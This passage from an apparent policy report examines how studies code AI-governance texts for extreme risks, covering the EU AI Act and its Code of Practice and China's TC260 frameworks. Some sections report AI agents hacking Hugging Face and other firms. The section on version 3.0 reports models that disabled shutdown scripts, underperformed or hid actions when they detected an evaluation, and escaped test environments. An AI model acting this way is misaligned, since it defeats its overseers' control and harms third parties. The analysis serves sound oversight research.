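Coders who agree on most documents may still disagree about the ones that matter. Suppose two people rate 50 provisions for direct coverage of bio-chemical misuse:

| | Coder 2: yes | Coder 2: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder 1: yes** | 6 | 3 |
| **Coder 1: no** | 3 | 38 |

The two coders agree on 44 of the 50 provisions, so raw agreement is 88 per cent. Most of this agreement comes from the 38 provisions that neither coder thought relevant. Coders who answered at random but mostly said "no" would also agree often.

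Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, given how often each coder says yes:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Each coder says yes to 9 of the 50 provisions, or 18 per cent. By chance, both would say yes to 0.18 × 0.18, or about 3 per cent, and both would say no to 0.82 × 0.82, or about 67 per cent. Expected agreement is the sum of these, 0.7048, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.7048) / (1 − 0.7048), or about 0.59. The coders achieved roughly 59 per cent of the agreement possible beyond chance.

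If the second coder wrote "no" for all 50 provisions without reading them, the two coders would still agree on 41, or 82 per cent. Kappa would be zero, because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Kappa also has a weakness, which is that it depends on how common the risk is. If the coders had both said yes to 22 provisions and both said no to 22, with the same six disagreements, raw agreement would still be 88 per cent but kappa would rise to 0.76. A low kappa for a rare risk may therefore reflect its rarity as well as poor coding, so researchers would do better to publish the whole table. In the example, the coders agreed on only half of the 12 provisions to which at least one of them said yes, which is probably the most useful figure for someone compiling a list of provisions on chemical weapons.

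On a three-point scale, ordinary kappa also treats a disagreement between 1 and 3 the same as one between 2 and 3. Weighted kappa penalises the larger gap more heavily. High agreement on any version of kappa doesn't mean the codes are correct, because two people with the same misleading instructions, or one model run twice, can make the same errors. Validation therefore also needs a set of documents whose correct codes experts have settled in advance.

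### What the maps show about extreme risks

Across the whole corpus, the MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the most covered subdomains include AI system security, privacy, transparency, and lack of capability or robustness. The least covered include AI welfare and rights, risks from interactions between AI agents, and the concentration of power. The extreme-risk subdomains are not on either list.

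*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, published in September 2026, gives exact counts for a narrower corpus. It uses the MIT classifications but includes only the 684 US federal government documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. This removes the problem of comparing countries, though the corpus still mixes enacted and proposed texts. The study defines a risk's breadth as the share of documents that mention it, and its depth as the share of those mentions that score 3.

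| Subdomain | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |

Federal documents mention attacks on AI systems about three times as often as cyberattacks and weapons that use AI, but they cover the latter in more depth. That depth is the third highest of all 24 subdomains, though no subdomain reaches 50 per cent. The documents mention AI pursuing its own goals far less often, and only ten in six years describe substantial measures against it. Even the count of 38 mentions may be too high, given the possible rate of false positives.

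The ratio of about three to one between weapons and own goals needs careful interpretation because the weapons subdomain merges several subjects. Schwab and colleagues label these subjects separately and found 11 risk-assessment provisions on CBRN weapons and 11 on loss of control. If they had combined CBRN with cyber, the merged label would have covered up to 32 provisions, also nearly three times as many as loss of control. The two datasets count different things in different countries, so the similar ratios are probably a coincidence. Still, merging categories can produce such a ratio even where legislators address CBRN weapons and loss of control equally often.

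The study's appendix also places the description of cyberattacks and weapons beside the label for fraud and scams, and vice versa. If only the descriptions were swapped, the figure of 112 documents on cyberattacks and weapons is correct. If the labels were swapped, the correct figure is 160, with 62 documents giving good coverage. The first explanation is simpler, since the main results also pair the weapons label with 112. But only 20 per cent of the documents filed under fraud mention finance and insurance, which is surprisingly few for documents about fraud. If 160 is correct, more documents cover cyberattacks and weapons than dangerous capabilities, but the share giving good coverage changes little, from 43 to 39 per cent.

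The study's counts are all meant to measure how much attention the documents give to risks. A narrow document has the same weight as a major executive action. According to the study, this may misrepresent coverage, and the archive may lack classified documents on national security.

### Categories drawn from the texts themselves

MIT's researchers started with a list of risks and searched for them in official texts. Zeng and colleagues did the reverse to build their taxonomy, AIR 2024. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* reports that they extracted 314 types of risk from government regulations and company policies.

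A taxonomy built up from the documents has a clear advantage for extreme risks. With 314 categories instead of 24, it can separate subjects that MIT's weapons subdomain combines, and its categories reflect distinctions that regulators and companies make. It also shows where a government and a company describe the same risk in different words.

A taxonomy drawn from existing texts can't contain a risk that none of them mentions. In the federal study, researchers found that none of the 684 documents addresses AI welfare and rights. They could identify this gap only because they used MIT's taxonomy, which already had a category for the subject, instead of building one from the documents. Such a taxonomy also becomes outdated as new texts appear. AIR 2024 came before California's SB 53, so it could not draw on the catastrophic risks defined in that law. The collection is now mainly of historical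 interest as a record of which risks governments and companies had written down by 2024.

### Scoring a small set of instruments

A third design covers fewer texts in more depth. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored 21 instruments against a list of risks, many of them from technical safety research. On the scale of 0 to 3, a 1 means that the instrument mentions the risk, and a 3 means that it contains provisions backed by enforcement. Unlike MIT's scale, this one accounts for legal force, and it gives credit for what a text mandates rather than what it implies.

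The scores are low. Alignment and control has the highest category average at 1.04, barely above a mention. Security and conflict averages 0.73, and economic and systemic risks come last at 0.30. Only 2 per cent of the pairings of one instrument with one risk score 3, almost all of them from two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Franklin concludes that governance follows what institutions can already do more than it follows the size of the risk.

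With 21 instruments, a single text can change a category's average. Franklin's set includes company policies, and one of them, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, scores 2.3 on alignment. If every instrument has equal weight, removing that policy would lower the category average from 1.04 to about 0.98, just below the level of a mention. The average for official texts alone is therefore probably lower than the headline figure. Franklin raises a related objection, that self-governance by companies creates a false sense of coverage.

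Scores also depend on which texts count as part of an instrument, and the EU AI Act is the clearest case. The Act sets a general duty to manage systemic risk, and its Code of Practice names the particular risks. A coder who reads only the Act's articles and gives no credit for implications will probably give a low security score, while one who also reads the Code will give a higher score. Franklin's category averages combine all 21 instruments, so we can't tell from them which reading produced the Act's score. A low security score for the Act alone would describe the wording of its articles but understate what EU rules as a whole require of a company that signs the Code.

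The choice also affects the averages. Suppose the Act scored 0 on security by itself and 2 when read with the Code. Reading them together would raise the average security score across the 21 instruments from 0.73 to about 0.83. Entering the Code as a separate, twenty-second instrument with a score of 2 would raise it to only about 0.79, even though the same texts would be in force.

### How weights decide a ranking

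An average also assumes that the steps on a scale are equal. On Franklin's scale, three instruments that each mention a risk average 1, and so do one instrument with enforceable provisions and two that ignore the risk. A company subject to all three instruments could face a penalty only in the second case.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* goes further and combines its counts with expert opinion. In an earlier survey, 272 experts had rated how vulnerable each sector of the economy is to each risk, from 1 to 5. The study converts a rating *v* to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts *s*, the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector:

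attention divergence = (*v* − 1) / 4 − *s*

If experts give finance a 5 for fraud, and the share of documents on fraud that mention finance (*s*) is 20 per cent, the divergence is 1 − 0.20, or 0.80. A second version includes depth by replacing *s* with √(*s* × *D*′), where *D*′ = 0.1 + 0.9*D*. *D* is the share of documents mentioning both the sector and the risk that give good coverage. In this example, the divergence would rise to 0.86 if none of the documents on fraud and finance gave good coverage, and fall to 0.67 if half did.

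The researchers score each sector by squaring its divergences for all 24 risks, averaging them and taking the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight. They present the result only as a ranking of sectors, because expert ratings and document shares don't measure the same thing. For example, if experts rate finance's vulnerability to fraud at 5, the formula shows a gap until every document on fraud mentions finance, although the rating doesn't mean that they all should. AI welfare distorts the scores further because no document mentions it, so every sector's full vulnerability rating counts as a gap. The researchers recalculated the results without it as a check.

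Comparisons of direct and indirect coverage face a simpler form of the same difficulty. Suppose framework A directly covers offensive cyber and bio-chemical misuse but does not cover loss of control at all. Framework B directly covers only offensive cyber, and a general safety duty covers the other two risks indirectly. If each directly covered risk earns one point and each indirectly covered risk earns *w* points, A scores 2 and B scores 1 + 2*w*.

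| Weight of indirect coverage (*w*) | Framework A | Framework B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | A leads |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | B leads |

The two texts don't determine the right value of *w*. A regulator who wants a developer to test for named dangers may set it near zero, while one who worries about risks nobody has listed yet may set it higher, because a general duty can cover those too. Legal force could change the ranking of A and B again, for example if A were voluntary guidance and B a statute with fines.

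Some rankings don't depend on the weight. If framework C had the same direct coverage as A and also covered loss of control indirectly, it would score at least as high as A for any *w* from 0 to 1. A study can report that result with some confidence if the two texts have similar legal force. For pairs such as A and B, it is more informative to publish the coverage of each risk separately and state the weight at which the order changes (here, 0.5).

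## The European Union: a general legal duty and a code that names the risks

The EU regulates the most capable AI models through three kinds of text. The articles of the AI Act set binding duties in general terms. The Act's recitals, introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, give examples of the dangers the legislature had in mind. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes in detail how a developer can meet the duties. Recital 110 and the Code name CBRN weapons, offensive cyber and problems of control, but the articles do not. EU coverage therefore counts as direct only if the coder includes the recitals or the Code.

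### The duty in the articles

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the legal definition of "systemic risk", which has three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, for example when many companies build products on one dangerous model.

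Article 51 determines which models fall under the rules. A model qualifies if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, still includes the presumption based on 10²⁵ operations.

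According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, this threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but they warned in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. If the Commission raised the threshold, fewer developers would have to address chemical weapons or loss of control, even though the definition of systemic risk would stay the same.

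Providers of qualifying models have four additional duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces in full. They must:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing aimed at finding systemic risks;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- document serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber threats.

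None of these duties names an extreme risk, but a provider that ignored such a risk would probably be in breach. A model that helped novices make a nerve agent, or helped criminals disable hospitals, would endanger public health and public security. Article 55 therefore covers bio-chemical misuse and offensive cyber indirectly. The duty to protect the model does not add to that coverage.

A provider could still dispute this reading by arguing that older models already give the same chemical instructions, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. On loss of control, it might argue that harm is not "reasonably foreseeable". This second argument became harder to maintain in July 2026. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that an agent running on two OpenAI models compromised the AI platform Hugging Face in an unexpected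 cyber operation.

Specialised tools are outside Article 55 altogether. Software that only designs molecules is not a general-purpose model, however toxic the compounds it proposes.

### The examples in recital 110

The European Commission's *Recital 110* page shows that the recital refers to all three risks. On CBRN, it mentions ways AI can lower barriers to entry, including for developing and using weapons. On cyber, it refers to "offensive cyber capabilities" and describes how models might enable people to discover and exploit vulnerabilities.

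The wording on control is less clear. The recital refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and, separately, to models that copy themselves or train other models. It doesn't mention a system that resists shutdown. Together, the two phrases describe loss of control clearly enough to count as direct coverage, though a strict coder might mark this as uncertain.

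The recital presents these examples as risks that "international approaches have so far identified". It could help a court reject a narrow reading of Article 55, though it doesn't require providers to test for any of these risks. A provider that claimed "public security" excluded deliberate misuse would have to explain why the recital mentions both intentional misuse and weapons development.

### The Code's four specified risks

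The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns examples of this kind into a fixed list. Appendix 1.4 defines four "specified systemic risks". CSET explains that signatories must always assess these risks.

| Specified risk | Definition in the Code | Examples in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling CBRN attacks or accidents | Significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors, or increasing the impact they could achieve, at any stage from design to use |
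| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in its goals, power-seeking |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems | Automated discovery of vulnerabilities, writing exploits, scaling up attacks |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, particularly over repeated exchanges |

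The CBRN definition is broader than bio-chemical misuse because it also covers accidents and radiological and nuclear weapons. The cyber definition is narrower than offensive cyber in general because it covers only large-scale, sophisticated attacks. Helping someone break into a former partner's email account is a crime, but it would hardly qualify. The definition of loss of control sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the loss to be irreversible.

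Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, a signatory must identify all four as systemic risks. It therefore can't leave out chemical weapons by arguing that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models, an argument it might make under Article 3 alone.

The signatory then develops and analyses scenarios for each risk. For the chemical part of the CBRN risk, for example, it might describe a novice who repeatedly asks why a synthesis fails, test how much the model's answers help, and estimate the probability and severity of an attack. If it judges the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must complete this process before placing the model on the market and keep monitoring the model afterwards.

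Under the Code, each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, including tiers that correspond to different levels of danger. It must justify the criteria and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework that contains them. Two signatories could still assess the same chemical risk and set different limits on what is acceptable.

### The search for other risks

A fixed list can become outdated, so the Code also requires signatories to search for risks beyond it. They start from five broad types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must draw on examples that include major accidents, concentration of power and non-human welfare. They then check whether each candidate risk meets the Act's definition of systemic risk.

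The Code lists possible sources of systemic risk to help signatories identify such risks, including a model's ability to evade human oversight, its ability to automate AI research, and its tendency to "collude" with other AI systems. If AI agents from several companies began coordinating in harmful ways, a signatory would have to consider whether this posed a systemic risk, even if it fitted none of the four named categories.

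Signatories must also take account of serious incidents and of near misses, which the Code defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. An escape that the developer quickly contained could count as a near miss.

### How the classification changes with the text

| Text | Bio-chemical misuse | Offensive cyber | Loss of control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 3 and 55 | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect, open to dispute | Bind providers of models with systemic risk, with fines |
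| Recital 110 | Direct | Direct | Direct, less clearly worded | Creates no duty but can guide interpretation |
| Code, Appendix 1.4 | Direct | Direct, for large-scale attacks | Direct | Voluntary, but a route to showing compliance |

A dataset with one row for the EU would probably label it "direct" and "binding". Each label is accurate for some part of the regime, but no single row of the table supports both. Labeling the EU "indirect" and "binding" would also be misleading, because it would omit that developers who sign the Code have agreed to assess each risk by name.

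Reading the Act and the Code together gives a better account of what a signatory has to do, because the Act imposes the legal duty and the Code sets out a detailed method for meeting it. A coder can record this as indirect coverage in binding law, with direct coverage in a linked voluntary text.

### High-risk uses and prohibited practices

The better-known parts of the AI Act do little to address extreme risks. The Act classifies a system as "high-risk" mainly by its intended purpose. Some high-risk systems are part of products already covered by safety rules, such as toys, cars and medical devices. Others make or inform decisions about people, for example in hiring or in detecting exam fraud. A classification based on intended purpose would normally miss the danger that a chatbot could help someone make a nerve agent, because no company markets a chatbot for that purpose.

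High-risk systems must have human oversight and adequate cybersecurity. Like the clauses on loan decisions and model security discussed earlier, these rules don't require a developer to find out whether its general-purpose model could help attackers or evade its supervisors.

The Act's prohibitions mostly concern practices that harm or unfairly treat individuals, such as social scoring. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 added bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. Such bans suit uses that are always unacceptable but are harder to apply to chemical knowledge that also has lawful uses. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* tested the Act against malicious uses of AI and found its coverage uneven.

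The same amendments postponed most high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028. The duties on systemic risk had already taken effect in August 2025.

### Signatories and non-signatories

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares. X signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which names the extreme risks, and Meta signed none of it. The Act applies to all of them if they place qualifying models on the EU market. This is true whether a provider is based inside or outside the EU, as Osborne Clarke's (2026) marked-up copy of the amended Act shows.

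Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but according to the European Commission text, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" that a provider has met its obligations. By contrast, Article 55 gives a provider that follows a harmonised standard a presumption of conformity for the obligations the standard covers. A European standards body writes such a standard at the Commission's request, and providers can rely on a code only until the standard is published.

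If a company refuses to sign the Code, the Commission assesses whether its alternative means of compliance are adequate. The Code's list doesn't bind that company, but it would find it hard to defend leaving out any of the four risks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports the Commission's position that all providers of the most advanced models must address CBRN incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, as well as threats to fundamental rights. The Commission therefore treats the named risks as part of the general duty.

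Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, likewise writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. If the Office takes that approach consistently, the Code will serve as the benchmark even for companies that rejected it. A court could still decide that Article 55 requires less.

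### Which incidents providers must report

The Act as adopted recognises four kinds of serious incident:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Like the OECD definition, these categories depend on harm that has already happened, so a harmless escape from a test environment probably wouldn't qualify. An agent breaking into a company and copying files might not qualify either, unless it seriously damaged property or infringed people's rights, for example by exposing personal data.

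The Code narrows the gap for cyber incidents. The law firm BCLP lists a reporting deadline of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Because breaches have their own deadline, a case can reach the AI Office even if nobody is hurt and no infrastructure fails.

In July 2026, the Commission learned of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic before the public did. The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official saying that both companies had informed the Commission bilaterally. The official didn't say whether the Act required them to.

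### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on systemic risk had applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. According to the news agency report *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, published by cash.ch, inadequate safeguards can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

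These powers matter most for the general duty. Before August, a provider could decide for itself that "systemic risk" excluded loss of control, and the Commission had no formal power to investigate or penalise it. The AI Office can now ask to see the provider's assessment and, if the provider's answers are insufficient, evaluate the model.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August according to Mätzler, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and summaries of training data. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk also received questions on Article 55.

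In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms. "Investigating" may overstate what had happened, since Mondaq describes requests for information as a preliminary step before formal proceedings. The inquiry continued in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which bears directly on loss of control.

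Bio-chemical misuse has been less prominent. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that current risks are mainly in cybersecurity and described biological weapons as a more serious danger for the future, according to cash.ch. The Code gives the two risks equal status, but incidents have so far drawn the regulator's attention to cyberattacks and loss of control.

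The AI Office's capacity to check what companies tell it is uncertain. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the Office's AI safety unit. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the work. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups and researchers argued that the most demanding obligations still depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, and to follow its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary.

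### Models still under test

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents occurred during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at that stage. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Yet Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development". The two provisions would be compatible if a provider had to consider how it developed a model, but only once it placed that model on the market. On that reading, the Act would barely cover a model that escaped before release.

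The Commission takes a broader view. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example. The article suggests this interpretation could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

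The Act may also apply to a model that a company uses only internally. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes guidelines under which the rules can cover such a model if its use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes code for a company's commercial service might qualify, but one used only in a laboratory experiment probably would not.

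The Code asks signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, so they have accepted that broader approach in principle. However, the Code defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, a category it takes from the Act. A company could therefore argue that the Act's exclusion for models in development also applies to the Code.

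The dispute affects loss of control more than the other two risks, because a model can evade its developer's control during testing, before it is released. A criminal who wants help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack usually needs access to the model, which most people gain only after release.

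## China: extreme risks named in guidance, general duties in binding rules

China's most detailed official account of extreme AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding. TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, published version 1.0 in September 2024 and has issued a new version every September since. The committee works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0 as the work of a broad coalition that included research laboratories, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

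The EU's voluntary Code also names extreme risks, but it is backed by a statutory duty, and the Chinese framework has no comparable backing. When the CAC announced version 2.0, it described the framework as a "technical document" (translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). The AGORA archive nevertheless marks TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) as "enacted", so a study that treated every enacted document as law would count it as binding.

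### The three risks in versions 1.0 and 2.0

TC260 lists offensive cyber risks twice in version 1.0. One entry covers people who use AI to find vulnerabilities, crack passwords, write malicious code or send phishing emails. The other covers "cyber weapons" that find and exploit flaws in a wide range of targets. Both entries count as direct coverage. TC260 separately classifies attacks on AI models, such as tampering with a model or poisoning its training data, as inherent risks of the technology.

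The countermeasures address the danger less well. Those for "cyberspace risks" protect a model from tampering and regulate how it outputs personal and other sensitive data. A provider could adopt both measures and still sell a model that writes malware on request. The closest measure is under "real-world risks", where TC260 recommends removing features that people might abuse.

In version 2.0, TC260 added a warning that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". In response, it proposes stronger assessment of security flaws that spread from a base model to the products built on it. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, and it does seem to miss the problem, because a model that a criminal trains to be malicious works as intended and doesn't depend on an inherited flaw.

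Version 1.0 also covers bio-chemical misuse directly. TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The list leaves out radiological weapons and adds missiles, so the label "CBRN" fits it only roughly.

For version 2.0, TC260 rewrote this entry to focus on knowledge. According to China Daily's summary of the passage, developers often train models on broad datasets that may include basic knowledge about such weapons. TC260 also said that extremists and terrorists could acquire the knowledge they need through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents while it answers.

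Sheehan and Singer quote one countermeasure from version 2.0, excluding sensitive data on these weapons from training. Version 1.0 already contained it in almost the same words. Excluding data limits what a model learns but does little to limit what a finished system can look up, which is the danger TC260 had just added. Version 1.0 also recommended tracing the end use of AI systems to prevent weapons manufacture, which could help whether a system learned the information in training or looked it up.

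Version 1.0 also covers loss of control directly. It describes a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to seize control from humans. However, it lists this risk under "ethical risks", beside discrimination and changing views on employment. The countermeasures for ethical risks are emergency controls for AI in key sectors and checks against discrimination. Elsewhere, TC260 asks developers for alignment algorithms that keep "value and ethical risks" controllable, and asks users in key sectors to keep AI under human control, but none of these measures requires anyone to test whether a model would copy itself.

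In version 2.0, TC260 added the possibility of a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before the AI starts to acquire resources, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The committee also adopted "preventing loss of control" as a principle and wrote an appendix on trustworthy AI that leaves the final decision at critical stages to people. For extreme situations, it proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control".

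### Inherent, application and derivative risks

Version 1.0 has two main categories of risk. Inherent risks, such as biased training data, come from the technology, and application risks come from how people use it. This version classifies all three extreme risks as application risks, although an AI seizing control by itself fits that category poorly.

*TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European standards liaison project in China, reports that version 2.0 added a category of derivative risks. These are wider effects on society and the environment, such as job losses and energy use. Loss of control probably moved to this category, because Geopolitechs lists AI "beyond human control" among the derivative risks. However, Geopolitechs attributes the three categories of risk to version 1.0, which has only two. Weapons knowledge seems to have stayed among the application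 risks, since China Daily describes it as a real-world threat, the heading version 1.0 used for it.

Comparing the versions by counting the risks in each category can be misleading when a risk changes category. If loss of control moved out of the application risks, a count of those risks would show it disappearing in 2025, even though TC260 gave it more attention that year.

### How the grading works

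Version 2.0 also introduced a rubric that grades how serious a risk is, based on the setting in which people use the AI, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. SESEC translates the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. An autonomous agent that balances electricity supply across several provinces would score high on all three factors and need much stricter safeguards than an AI tool that suggests titles for a school newspaper, which would presumably score low on all three.

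The rubric suits systems with a known use. Like the EU's high-risk category, it could miss a general-purpose chatbot that helps someone make a nerve agent, because only the "level of intelligence" factor would reliably raise the chatbot's grade. TC260 also left it to sector regulators to adapt the rubric, and a general-purpose chatbot doesn't belong to any one sector.

Sheehan and Singer describe the system as high-level and a bit bureaucratic, but TC260 moved quickly to develop it. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on classification and grading. In version 1.0, TC260 had recommended registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold. This would have been closer to the compute thresholds in EU and Californian law, although TC260 did not propose a number.

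### Version 3.0

On 14 September 2026, TC260 released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The earlier versions mostly treat loss of control as a future danger, but *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats some of it as a problem with present models.

A box in TC260's guidance describes industry reports of models that kept working after an order to shut down by altering or disabling the shutdown script. In the same reports, other models lowered their performance or hid their actions when they detected an evaluation, and some broke out of their test environments and intruded into real external systems to improve their scores, which resembles the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. TC260 classifies this behaviour as an inherent risk, a fault of the model, but lists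 escape from human control in general among the derivative risks. The same extreme risk therefore appears in two categories, and a researcher who coded only the derivative risks would miss the most specific passage about it.

TC260 now distinguishes cyberattackers who use AI from AI agents that start attacks on their own. An agent with a legitimate task might break the rules, form the intention to attack and carry out the attack without any instruction. The entry on such agents covers both offensive cyber and loss of control. TC260 lists it among the application risks, although the example involves no misuse.

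The preface singles out automated cyberattacks and self-improving AI but doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons. A second appendix deals with agents. The Korean OhmyNews commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* compares this appendix to personnel management because each agent receives an identity and minimal permissions, needs human approval for high-risk operations, and loses its credentials when it is taken out of service.

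Version 3.0 is still guidance. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that it is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. A company that ignored it might therefore face closer scrutiny from regulators, even though it had broken no rule.

### What translation does to the coding

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. A sentence in the preface to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), by CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, compares AI *anquan* with network *anquan* and data *anquan*. A translator would normally write "AI safety", "cybersecurity" and "data security". The bodies behind a 2025 industry pledge used both words, "Security and Safety", in its English title, which IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reproduces.

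The Chinese word *anquan* can be translated as "security" or "safety", and the choice can change how an English-speaking coder classifies a rule that requires providers to carry out an *anquan* assessment. A coder who reads "security assessment" may think it covers only whether outsiders can break into the system, and record coverage of chemical weapons as absent. The same coder may record indirect coverage after reading "safety assessment", even though the provider's duty is identical. The coder therefore needs to check the list of things that the assessment has to examine.

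The double meaning also weakens the argument that a duty to make a model "safe" excludes criminal misuse, so a general duty may cover such misuse more easily in Chinese than in English.

A keyword search for "loss of control" would count several different problems as the same extreme risk, because TC260 uses the phrase in several senses. In version 1.0, it can mean that a system in finance or traffic fails after improper use or an outside attack. In version 2.0, the entry on weapons concerns "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities", meaning that dangerous information reaches the wrong people. Version 3.0 uses *shikong* (失控) for runaway agents and for a single robot that goes wrong within a group.

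Official translations can be inconsistent. TC260 supplied the English text of version 1.0 itself, and version 3.0 has English and Chinese contents pages. The English one calls one category "secondary" risks in the chapter on risks and "derivative" risks in the chapter on countermeasures, although the Chinese uses the same word, *yansheng* (衍生), in both places. Someone reading only the English could conclude that TC260 had proposed no countermeasures for secondary risks.

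### What the binding rules cover

According to Sheehan and Singer, China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content. That purpose affects which extreme risks the rules can cover.

| Text | Status | Route to extreme risks |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding on services offered to the public | Illegal content, national security |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | Binding | Network security; a general article on AI |
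| Cybersecurity incident reporting measures (2025) | Binding on network operators | Network security |
| Measures on human-like services (2026) | Binding | Probably illegal content |
| Joint guidelines on AI agents (2026) | Legal force open to dispute | Name "operational loss of control" |
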